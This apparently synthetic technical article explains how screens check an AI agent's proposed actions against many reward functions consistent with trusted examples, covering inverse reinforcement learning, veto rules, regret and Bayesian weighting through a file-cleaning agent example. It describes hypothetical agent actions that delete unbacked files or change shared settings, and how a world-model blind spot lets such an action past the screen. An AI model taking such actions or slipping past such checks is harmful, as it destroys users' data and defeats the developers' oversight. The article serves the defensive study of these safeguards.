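# Screening AI actions against reward functions consistent with trusted examples

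## Why trusted examples leave many reward functions open

Screening is a safety check on an AI agent's actions. Before the agent acts, a program scores the proposed action with a collection of reward functions and blocks it if enough of them rate it as harmful. A reward function assigns a number to a state, an action or an outcome, with higher numbers meaning better. Every reward function in the collection fits the same trusted examples, which are demonstrations, choices or labels that the developers accept as showing acceptable behaviour.

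Screening uses a collection of reward functions, although one would be simpler, because a good one is very hard to write by hand for most real tasks, and many reward functions fit any set of examples equally well. A reward function is consistent with the examples if they are good choices under it, exactly or approximately. The candidate set contains the reward functions that remain possible given the examples. Two candidates can rate every example alike and still rate an action that no example covers differently, and screening treats that difference as a warning.

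### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An optimal policy collects the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

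Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for reward functions that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for the case where each state carries its own reward. A policy π is optimal under R if and only if, for every action a,

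(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In the inequality, R is a list of rewards, one per state. P_π is the table of probabilities for moving between states under the policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state by adding up the discounted rewards that the policy collects from that state onwards. Multiplying those values by P_π gives the expected value of the next state under the policy, and multiplying them by P_a gives the same for action a. The inequality holds if, in every state, the policy's action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

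Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and switch, and the observed policy stays in state 1 and switches out of state 2. The matrix condition for this policy to be optimal reduces to R(1) ≥ R(2). Rewards of 5 and 4 meet this condition, as do a million and −3, or 0 and 0.

The zero reward is always a solution. If R is zero everywhere, the left side of the condition is zero for every policy and environment, which meets the requirement that it be at least zero. An agent with this reward gains nothing from any state, so every behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that further observation never rules out the zero reward, since it passes every new test in the same way.

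Excluding the zero reward by hand does not help much. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), for any policy in any environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal, and if the policy never randomises, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy. Even careless or destructive demonstrations therefore have reward functions that fit them perfectly. Since a good fit is no evidence that the examples were good, developers have to judge for themselves whether to trust them.

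Much of the older work used a rule of thumb to pick one reward function from the many that fit the examples. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, argue that an algorithm should describe the space of solutions instead of returning one answer. Screening needs such a description because it compares reward functions to find where they disagree.

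The setting carries over to language models with little change. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown, so developers have to build it from human data, usually as a reward model, which is a neural network trained to act as a reward function.

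### Which ambiguity matters

Much of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. So rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same optimal policies as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious harmless change. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The agent gains an amount on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so over a long run nearly all the added reward cancels and the optimal policies stay the same.

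Other differences between reward functions affect behaviour only in situations that nobody has observed yet. Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that x is the only square with any reward, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y whenever one of the shortest paths to x allows it. Observing the agent in that maze alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Moving the walls can, because in a rearranged maze the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

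Amin and Singh also measured how much a single environment leaves undetermined about the rewards. Each grid had 100 squares, of which one carried a reward of 10, five carried 1 and the rest carried nothing. They generated 100 random mazes and applied a standard selection rule to each under several settings. Even the best combination of maze and setting gave an estimate that was off by more than 5, half the full range of rewards, on its worst square. An experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can recover the rewards with a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but Amin and Singh call that degree of control unrealistic.

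Some ambiguity would remain even with infinite data of the same kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what stays undetermined for demonstrations and for several kinds of comparison. By their test, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in the developers' intended use. Most kinds of data meet this condition when that use is to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from.

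Skalse and colleagues find that the reward is almost unconstrained in states an optimal demonstrator never visits, which becomes a problem when the agent enters those states. About the only limit is that leaving the demonstrated path can't be better than staying on it, since the demonstrator could have left and did not.

Even in familiar states, reward functions that fit the training data can disagree if actions begin to have different effects. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability during training, and the data fix its average reward at 1. Rewards of 1 for both outcomes fit the data, but so do 101 for X and −99 for Y, or −99 for X and 101 for Y. If X then comes up 60% of the time after deployment, the action's expected reward under these three functions is 1, 21 and −19, respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition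 probabilities differ between training and deployment, a reward function that fits the training data perfectly can give the action any expected reward. The result requires reward functions that depend on the state an action leads to, and fails for those that depend only on the current state and the action.

### How screening works

A screening system has to do the following each time the agent wants to act.

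1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A world model, meaning a program that predicts what actions lead to, predicts the consequences of the proposal and of the default action. The default action is the one that the system takes whenever it blocks a proposal.
3. Each candidate reward function scores both predictions. Subtracting the default's score from the proposal's score gives a difference, and a negative difference means that this candidate rates the proposal as harmful.
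4. A decision rule combines the differences from all the candidates.
5. The system carries out the proposal, blocks it and takes the default action, or refers the proposal to a person.

Most of the dispute about screening concerns the fourth step and which reward functions to include in the candidate set. Under the any-veto rule, a single negative difference blocks the action. Other rules weight each candidate by its plausibility, or use an ensemble of separately trained reward models as the candidate set and measure how much their scores vary.

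Referring a case to a person settles that case and also adds a new trusted example, drawn from the kind of situation that the old examples missed. Amin and Singh got the same kind of new example by rearranging a maze.

### A file-cleaning agent

Consider an agent whose job is to free disk space. Three numbers describe each of its actions: g, the gigabytes freed; u, the number of deleted files that had no backup; and s, the number of shared settings changed. The default action is to do nothing.

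The developers have two trusted examples, in which an operator freed 1 GB and 3 GB. Both times the operator freed all the space available in a folder of backed-up files, with no shared settings within reach, so u and s were zero. The developers consider three candidate reward functions, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by how plausible they find each one. R1 = g counts only the space freed, R2 = g − 10u also subtracts ten points for each file lost without a backup, and R3 = g − 20s instead subtracts twenty for each shared setting changed.

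The agent now has three possible proposals, A, B and C.

| Action | g | u | s | R1 (weight 0.6) | R2 (weight 0.3) | R3 (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted example, 1 GB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted example, 3 GB | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | −15 |

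The three candidates give identical scores on the trusted examples, and each rates the operator's choice as the best available. The examples therefore provide no evidence for one candidate over another, and the candidates' weights do not change. A thousand more demonstrations in similar folders would not change them either, because the penalties for u and s would never apply.

Proposal A resembles the examples and scores alike under all the candidates. The scores for B and C differ between candidates. B scores below doing nothing only under R2, and C does so only under R3, though by a much wider margin. None of the three scores below doing nothing under R1. Skalse and colleagues propose a test by which the ambiguity is harmless for A but not for B or C.

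An action the operator didn't take is evidence about the reward function only if the operator could have taken it. If the operator had been able to take action B and had freed 3 GB instead, that choice would count against R1 and R3, since both rate B at 8. Similarly, if the system refers B to the operator, R1 and R3 are no longer consistent with the operator's choices if the operator refuses, and R2 is no longer consistent if the operator approves.

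The examples are also consistent with far more than three candidates. Any function of the form g − au − bs fits, for any numbers a and b. One of these is g + 10u, which gives a bonus for destroying files that have no backup. The function −g does not fit, because it rates the operator's clean-ups as worse than doing nothing. Someone has already chosen R1, R2 and R3 from the many functions that fit.

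This all assumes that the world model's predictions are correct. If one of the files in B has no backup but the world model fails to represent this, it outputs u = 0, and the three scores become 8, 8 and 8. No candidate can then flag the action, so no decision rule can correct the error.

### Why harm needs a reference action and a fixed scale

The screen has to compare each action with the default action because the harmless changes described above can change the sign of a raw score. For example, adding 10 to every score that R2 gives produces a function that leads to the same choices in every situation but scores B at 8 instead of −2. A simpler screen that blocked any action with a negative score would flag B under R2 and pass it under the new function. Subtracting the score for doing nothing, which is now 10, gives B −2 again, because the subtraction cancels any constant added to every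 score.

Shaping changes the reward of single steps, so two equivalent candidates can rank two actions differently over the next step, though their rankings match over a long enough run. Balakrishnan and colleagues show that when the shaping terms of a run are summed, only one term for the starting state and one for the final state remain, and that discounting shrinks the final term towards zero as the run gets longer. The proposal and the default share a starting state, so that term drops out of the comparison. But if the world model predicts only a few steps ahead, the final term remains and causes some differences in ranking that are unrelated to harm.

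The choice of default affects which actions the screen flags as harmful. If the default were a routine clean-up that frees 3 GB, proposal A would score −1 under all three candidates, and the screen would flag a harmless action because it frees too little space. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a disk cleaner, since an idle disk cleaner rarely breaks anything. For an agent steering a vehicle, doing nothing may be close to the worst option, and almost any action would look harmless by comparison.

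Subtraction does not correct for scale. If R3 is multiplied by 100, it still fits both examples and leads to the same choices in every situation, but C now scores −1,500. A rule that uses only the sign of each difference gives the same result as before, but a rule that adds up the candidates' scores, or allows harm up to some limit, may not. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe an extreme case in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. The set of reward functions consistent with a demonstrated policy is unbounded, so every policy could do infinitely badly under the worst of them. Assessing the worst case therefore requires limiting the rewards to a fixed range. The usual range is −1 to 1, and Lazzati and Metelli note that nobody knows what bias this choice introduces.

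The bias is easy to produce in the file-cleaning case. R3's margin against C is 15 points, 7.5 times R2's margin of 2 points against B. Rescaling each candidate so that its best and worst scores in the table are exactly one point apart, in the spirit of the standard form that Amin and Singh use, shrinks R3's margin to about 0.65 and R2's to about 0.29. The ratio falls to about 2.3, although the files and settings are the same. The candidates in the example avoid this by sharing a unit, one point per gigabyte, so in R3, one changed setting cancels out 20 GB of freed space. That exchange rate is a judgement that the two trusted examples neither support nor contradict.

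In principle, data can supply the scale. When people compare two behaviours, they make more mistakes if the two are close in value. Under a common formula for such mistakes, the size of the gap can be calculated from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues show that, under this formula, unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length would determine the reward for everything that can happen. Perfectly accurate comparisons provide less information, because they give only the order. The result depends heavily on the assumed formula, which real people rarely follow exactly. For the file-cleaning agent, operators would also have to compare lost files and changed settings with gigabytes freed, many times.

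## The case for letting any consistent reward function block an action

The any-veto rule blocks an action if any candidate reward function scores it below the default. The argument for this rule assumes that the candidate set contains the true reward function, which correctly ranks actions by what the developers want. If every candidate scores an action at least as high as the default, then the true one does too. The action is therefore no worse than the default by the developers' own standard, even though nobody knows which candidate is the true one.

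*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) makes the same argument for imitating an expert driver. It compares a policy with the expert instead of with a default action, and it uses cost functions, where lower is better. If a policy's cost is no higher than the expert's under the worst cost function in a set, it is also no higher under the true cost function, provided the set contains that function.

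For the file-cleaning agent, only proposal A passes, since R2 blocks B and R3 blocks C. R3 has a plausibility weight of only 0.1, but the rule doesn't use that weight, so misjudging R3's plausibility can't let C through.

Adding a wrong reward function to the set is also safe, because it may block more actions but never unblocks one. Developers who are unsure whether a candidate belongs can therefore include it, risking only the loss of useful work. If its assumptions hold, the any-veto guarantee covers every action the screen accepts, however many it reviews. By contrast, a screen that misses one harmful proposal in a thousand will probably let one through after a few thousand of them.

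### From examples to a linear program

Infinitely many reward functions fit the trusted examples, so a screen can't check them one by one as it could with three candidates. It can still check them all if rewards are linear in a few features. A feature is a measurable property of an action or state, such as g, u or s. A linear reward function multiplies each feature by a feature weight and adds up the results. If φ(a) is the list of features of action a, and w is the list of feature weights, the score of a is w · φ(a). For example, R2 has feature weights of 1, −10 and 0.

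Each trusted example limits w. If the operator chose x when y was available, a consistent reward function must score x at least as high as y, so w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0. The operator who freed 1 GB could have done nothing instead, so w_g ≥ 0. The 3 GB example gives 3w_g ≥ 0, which is the same condition. Neither example limits w_u or w_s.

To screen a proposal a against the default d, a program solves the following problem.

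minimise w · (φ(a) − φ(d))

subject to w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0 for every trusted choice x and every available alternative y, with each feature weight between a lower and an upper limit

This is a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly even with many variables. The w that it finds is the candidate that scores the proposal lowest relative to the default. If the minimum is negative, at least one candidate scores the proposal below the default, so the screen blocks the action. If the minimum is zero or more, no candidate does. The zero reward fits any examples, but it never blocks an action because it scores the proposal and the default equally.

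Suppose the developers keep w_g = 1, or one point per gigabyte, and let w_u range from −10 to 0 and w_s from −20 to 0. The minimum scores are 2 for A, −2 for B and −15 for C, so the verdicts are the same as before. But an action that frees 25 GB, deletes one file without a backup and changes one shared setting scores 25, 15 and 5 under R1, R2 and R3. It passes all three hand-written candidates because each penalises at most one kind of damage. The linear program finds g − 10u − 20s, which fits the examples just as well and scores the action at −5.

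Each new example adds an inequality. If the system refers B to the operator and the operator approves it, then 8 + w_u ≥ 0, which rules out any w_u below −8. The lowest score for B rises to 0, so B passes from then on. An action that loses one such file to free 7 GB still fails because its lowest score is −1.

Operators don't always make the best choice. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, allow for this by counting a reward function as consistent if the expert comes within some margin ε of the best possible result under it. A wider margin admits more candidates and so makes the screen stricter. In the file-cleaning case, if the developers set ε to 0.3 and no longer fix w_g at 1, a w_g of −0.1 is consistent with the examples. Proposal A's lowest score under any candidate is then −0.2, so a strict veto blocks even A. To be useful, the screen would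 have to ignore small negative differences.

### Planning for the worst case

A screen waits for a proposal and accepts or blocks it. The same reasoning can instead choose the agent's whole policy. When rewards are linear, the value of a policy π is w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature over time. A worst-case planner picks the policy whose lowest value across the candidate set is as high as possible, a criterion known as maximin:

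max over π of min over w of w · μ(π)

Apprenticeship learning means learning to act from an expert's behaviour when the reward is unknown. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's feature totals, so the apprentice performs about the same as the expert, even when the expert performs badly. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) instead treat the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the feature weights. The apprentice's payoff is its own value minus the expert's. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the developers have to know which features are good and which are bad.

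The apprentice can always at least match the expert in this game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the outcome is the same if the opponent chooses the reward function first. The apprentice can then play the best policy for that reward function, which is at least as good as the expert's. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the apprentice does strictly better.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm begins with equal feature weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst compared with the expert. It returns a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds grows with log k, where k is the number of features, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The demonstrations only set the standard the apprentice is compared against, and don't restrict the opponent's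 choice of weights. Setting the expert's totals to zero produces a version that needs no expert and maximises the worst-case value.

Huang and colleagues do use the demonstrations to narrow the set of reward functions, and they give a small example of how this changes the answer. An expert takes the top one of two routes, which earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice, since the expert is never more than 20 short of the best route. Worst-case planning takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. Apprenticeship learning stays on the top route because the bottom one falls 10 short of the expert under the first reward function. An any-veto screen with the top route as its default would block the bottom route for the same reason, so a worst-case planner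 and an any-veto screen can disagree even when they use the same candidate reward functions.

For whole policies, a consistent reward function must satisfy an inequality for every policy the expert could have followed, and there are infinitely many. Huang and colleagues avoid writing them all out by testing feature weights with an ordinary reinforcement learning solver. If the best policy the solver finds under those weights beats the expert by more than ε, the weights are inconsistent, and that policy gives an inequality they violate.

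The exact solution uses the ellipsoid method, which encloses all possible solutions in an ellipsoid and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, the method cuts away the part of the ellipsoid that the inequality excludes and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The running time grows only polynomially with problem size, but the method is often slow in practice.

Their faster alternative, follow-the-perturbed-leader, plays the game over many rounds. In each round, the agent adopts the best policy for the sum of all the feature weights so far plus random noise. The opponent picks the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of the agent's past feature totals, also with noise. The final policy is a mixture of the agent's policies from all rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture's worst-case value after T rounds is within a constant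 divided by √T of the best possible, so halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds.

In a grid-world test, the expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth. In 100 runs, the worst-case policy never entered the fifth terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert. A comparison policy, which assumed a random reward between −1 and 0 for the fifth terrain, did cross it. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the worst-case policy could not always avoid the fifth terrain, but it kept a greater distance and entered it much less often than the comparison policy. On an ordinary desktop computer, the method took an average of 3,324 seconds (about 55 minutes) for a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features.

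These results show that the algorithm works, but they are weak evidence that it prevents harm. The demonstrations don't constrain the reward for the fifth terrain, so the worst consistent reward function gives that terrain the lowest reward allowed, and the policy avoids it whether or not it is dangerous. Huang and colleagues also chose maps on which the agent could reach the goal under every consistent reward function, so the experiment left out maps on which caution might have stopped the agent from finishing its task.

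Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how a new example can relax the worst case. In CartPole, a standard control task, a cart has to balance a pole by moving left and right. They added a blue zone to the left, which subtracted 2 points per step, and a yellow zone to the right, which added 2 points per step. They didn't tell the agent either value. One expert had practised with only the blue zone and another with only the yellow zone. An agent that learned from the first expert kept to a narrow strip and avoided both zones. After it also received the second expert's policy, it moved further right, into the yellow zone.

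### Worst-case value and regret

Maximin rates a policy poorly for scoring badly under some reward function, even if every other policy would too. Minimax regret corrects for this by comparing each policy with the best one available under the same reward function. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a single decision as the loss from taking it instead of the best decision under the true utility function. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea to policies by choosing the one whose largest regret across the candidate reward functions is smallest.

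The two criteria can be compared on the file-cleaning agent's four options. Option B has the best score under R1 and R3, with 8 under each, and option C has the best score under R2, with 5.

| Action | Lowest score | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Regret under R3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
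| C | −15 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

Maximin and minimax regret both choose A. If A were unavailable, maximin would do nothing, but minimax regret would choose B and delete a file that has no backup. Minimax regret counts the failure to free 8 GB as a loss like any other, and here that loss outweighs the possible harm. This makes sense for an agent that loses a lot by doing nothing. But as a screening rule, minimax regret lacks the main guarantee of the any-veto rule, because an action with low regret can still be worse than the default.

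Regret gives a different guarantee. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever candidate reward function is the true one. Regan and Boutilier consider regret a more intuitive measure than worst-case value, which they say generally leads to conservative policies. But regret is harder to compute. The maximin method they used for comparison needs only a pair of linear programs, whereas their exact regret method was practical only for small problems. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Kim, 2012) also describes the regret problem as intractable.

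Regan and Boutilier found regret especially useful for deciding what to ask a person, which matters for a screen that refers cases to people. Their system started with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each state-action pair, and asked simulated users whether a reward was above the midpoint of its bounds. It chose each question by how far apart the bounds were and how often the current policy, or the policy that exposed its largest regret, would use the pair. On 20 random problems with 50 rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained.

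On a larger problem, assigning computing resources to servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The system had asked about only 12% of the 900 pairs, compared with 68% when maximin guided the questions. After the early stages, the regret-based system even had the better worst-case value, because its questions were more informative. However, the simulated users always answered correctly, which real operators wouldn't.

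### Why the candidate set needs limits

Huang and colleagues keep every feature weight between −1 and 1, and Regan and Boutilier also assume a bounded set of reward functions. Without such limits, every policy's worst-case value would be infinitely bad, because subtracting any constant from all of a reward function's rewards leaves it consistent with the trusted examples.

Regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels when the planner compares two policies under the same reward function. But Lazzati and Metelli give a counterexample in which regret still diverges. An expert has three actions in the starting state and always takes the first. The agent must act in a new environment, where the first action keeps it in the starting state but it can also leave for another state. One consistent reward function assigns 0 to every action in the starting state and k to every action in any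 other state. It fits the demonstrations because every policy is optimal under it in the expert's environment.

In the new environment, an agent that copies the expert collects nothing under this reward function, while one that leaves at once collects k on every later step, for a discounted total of γk/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the copying agent scores 900 points less if k is 100 and 9,000 less if k is 1,000, and the demonstrations put no limit on k.

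Departing from the expert doesn't help, because another consistent reward function gives a reward of k for the expert's action and nothing for the other actions in the starting state. Under that function, an agent that randomises between the expert's action and others loses an amount that also grows with k. Lazzati and Metelli find similar functions for the remaining policies. Every policy's largest regret is therefore infinite, so all policies are equally good by this criterion.

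A screen that uses only the sign of each difference isn't affected by the overall scale, but it still needs limits on how candidate reward functions trade one feature against another. Suppose one gigabyte is worth one point and w_u, the weight on each file lost without a backup, can't go below −10. An action that loses one such file then passes once it frees 10 GB. With a limit of −1,000 it would have to free 1,000 GB, and with no limit, no amount of space would be enough.

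Lazzati and Metelli's *On the partial identifiability in reward learning* (2025) proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret in a new environment that has different transition probabilities and may have a spending limit. In a later paper, they call this method potentially too conservative and generally hard to compute, and propose planning with an average of the consistent reward functions instead.

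### Staying among safe demonstrations

The any-veto rule can also work with constraints that every safe demonstration obeys, instead of reward functions. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers demonstrators who pursue different goals under the same safety rules, such as drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance from other cars. Each constraint limits the expected total of some cost, and each cost is linear in known features. The learner is given demonstrations that are all safe, but not the costs, the limits or the demonstrators' goals.

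Suppose an unknown constraint is linear in a policy's feature totals and has an upper limit of 10, and two demonstrations have values of 4 and 8. A policy whose feature totals are the average of theirs has a value of 6, which is also within the limit. The same holds for any weighted average of any number of safe demonstrations under any linear constraint. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations (for two, the line segment between them), so every policy in the hull is safe.

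Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee. For any policy outside the hull, there are constraints that every demonstration satisfies but the policy violates. So if any linear constraint that fits the demonstrations can block a policy, the policies that remain are exactly those in the hull.

A reward function can't always replace a constraint. Suppose a rule allows an agent to take a shortcut on at most half of its trips, and the best safe policy takes it exactly half the time. A reward function that makes this policy optimal must give both routes equal reward, but then always taking the shortcut is also optimal, which breaks the rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some environments every reward function that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an unsafe optimal policy. A candidate set of only reward functions may therefore be unable to express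 such a rule.

The hull method consistently returned safe policies over 100 random seeds in 10 × 10 grid worlds with 20 goals and 10 cells where the agent's visits were limited. It did so even when the goals or the movement rules changed after training. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies. Directly copying the demonstrations worked as well as the hull method unless the movement rules changed, in which case it produced unsafe policies.

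In a driving simulator, the method learned from left and right turns at a junction and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe both in this task and among more aggressive drivers, but needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. Sometimes the search found no policy inside the hull, so the system used a default controller that waited before the junction and earned no reward.

For the file-cleaning agent, the trusted examples are the points (1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) in terms of g, u and s, and their hull is the line segment between them. Proposal A, at (2, 0, 0), lies on it and passes. Suppose the agent instead proposes to free 8 GB of fully backed-up files without changing any shared settings. R1, R2 and R3 all score this at 8, but the method blocks it because (8, 0, 0) lies outside the hull. The rule "never free more than 3 GB at a time" fits both examples and would forbid the action.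 Even doing nothing lies outside the hull, because "always free at least 1 GB" also fits both examples, so the developers would have to add this default to the list of safe examples.

The three candidates accept the 8 GB clean-up only because the developers have already decided that freeing more space is always better. They can build the same judgement into the hull method by leaving g out of the features that constraints may use. Both examples have u = 0 and s = 0, so the 8 GB clean-up then matches them exactly and passes. B and C still fail, as does any action that loses even one file without a backup, no matter how much space it frees. Lindner and colleagues list the need for suitable features among the method's main limitations, along with the assumption that every demonstration is safe.

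## The case for weighting reward functions by plausibility

The any-veto rule lets a far-fetched candidate block an action as easily as a plausible one. Suppose neither of the operator's two clean-ups took place on a Tuesday. Let t be 1 if the agent deletes files on a Tuesday and 0 otherwise. The reward function R4 = g − 50t then fits both trusted examples perfectly, and on a Tuesday it scores proposal A at −48. R4 is implausible, but if it is in the candidate set, the any-veto rule blocks routine clean-ups every Tuesday.

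The same trick works against any proposal, because every new action differs from the examples in some respect and some consistent reward function penalises that difference. Developers can exclude R4 by hand, but only because they find it implausible, so in effect they give it a weight of zero and every other candidate full weight.

Weights allow for judgements in between. If R4 gets a weight of 0.001 and the other candidates share the rest, proposal A's average score on a Tuesday falls from 2 to 1.95, and the clean-up goes ahead. R2, with a weight of 0.3, still counts heavily against B.

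Developers usually calculate these weights with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a weight before they consider the trusted examples. They multiply each weight by the likelihood, the probability that the operator would have acted as observed if that candidate were the true reward function. They then rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights.

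### Learning weights from imperfect choices

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a likelihood for experts who usually choose well but sometimes slip. In state s, the expert takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted reward that R gives for taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β expresses confidence in the expert. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and when β is large the expert almost always takes the best action. The likelihood of a set of examples is the product of these probabilities.

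The file-cleaning agent's two examples left the candidates' weights unchanged, but the operator's answer to a question about proposal B changes them. The table gives the posterior weights after one answer, treating the question as a choice between B and doing nothing.

| Operator's answer | β | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Refuses B | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
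| Refuses B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Approves B | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

If the operator approved B by mistake, a screen that requires exact consistency would permanently discard R2. With β = 0.5, R2 instead keeps a weight of about 0.11, and a single later refusal raises it to 0.83. However, this result depends on β, which the developers have to choose or estimate. At other values of β, the same refusal moves R2 to 0.43 or 0.95.

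The arithmetic is easy with three candidates, but with infinitely many, the rescaling step would require summing all their weights. Ramachandran and Amir avoid this sum by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior weight.

1. The program starts from some reward function and computes its optimal policy.
2. It picks a neighbouring reward function at random from a fine grid.
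3. It divides the neighbour's posterior weight by the current one's. The unknown total appears in both and cancels.
4. It moves to the neighbour if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. It repeats from the second step and collects the reward functions it visits as samples.

PolicyWalk saves time by keeping the current optimal policy and updating it only when the new reward function makes another action better. If the prior is uniform over a small enough range of rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

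Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random environments of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of flawed simulated expert. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards and policies substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler whose steps are much simpler to compute. It scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous state spaces.

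The simplest way to use the samples is to average them. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. This holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function. If only expected performance matters, an agent can therefore replace the candidate set with that one reward function.

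### Equal weights are not neutral

The posterior depends on the prior wherever the examples provide no evidence, and those are the cases that matter in screening. Ramachandran and Amir suggest matching the prior to the task. They recommend a Laplacian prior, sharply peaked at zero, when most states carry almost no reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range when there are a few valuable goals. For adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since whether a door is locked rarely matters once the player has the treasure.

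Developers with no such knowledge might give every consistent reward function the same weight, but the verdicts can then depend on the range of functions they consider. For the file-cleaning agent, suppose the weight on lost files, w_u, is uniform between −10 and 10, and the weight on changed settings, w_s, is uniform between −20 and 20. Both average zero, so the mean reward function is R1, and B passes with a score of 8. If the ranges are instead −10 to 0 and −20 to 0, the mean becomes g − 5u − 10s. B still passes, with 3, but C fails with −5.

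Lazzati and Metelli found a subtler bias in the common uniform prior, which lets every reward vary independently between −1 and 1. In some environments, one policy is optimal for a larger volume of these reward functions than another, so the prior favours certain behaviour before any expert has acted. Their alternative limits the values that the rewards lead to instead of the rewards themselves, so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of reward functions. This holds in the environment where the expert acted but may fail in a new one.

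They then average all the reward functions that fit the expert within those limits. This average, the reward centroid, has a simple formula and needs no sampling. If the expert always acts optimally, then after rescaling it gives

- 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits
- 0 to every other action in those states
- 1/A to every action in states the expert never visits, where A is the number of actions.

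If the expert chooses actions using the noisy formula, each action's reward is instead the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the expert's most common action in that state.

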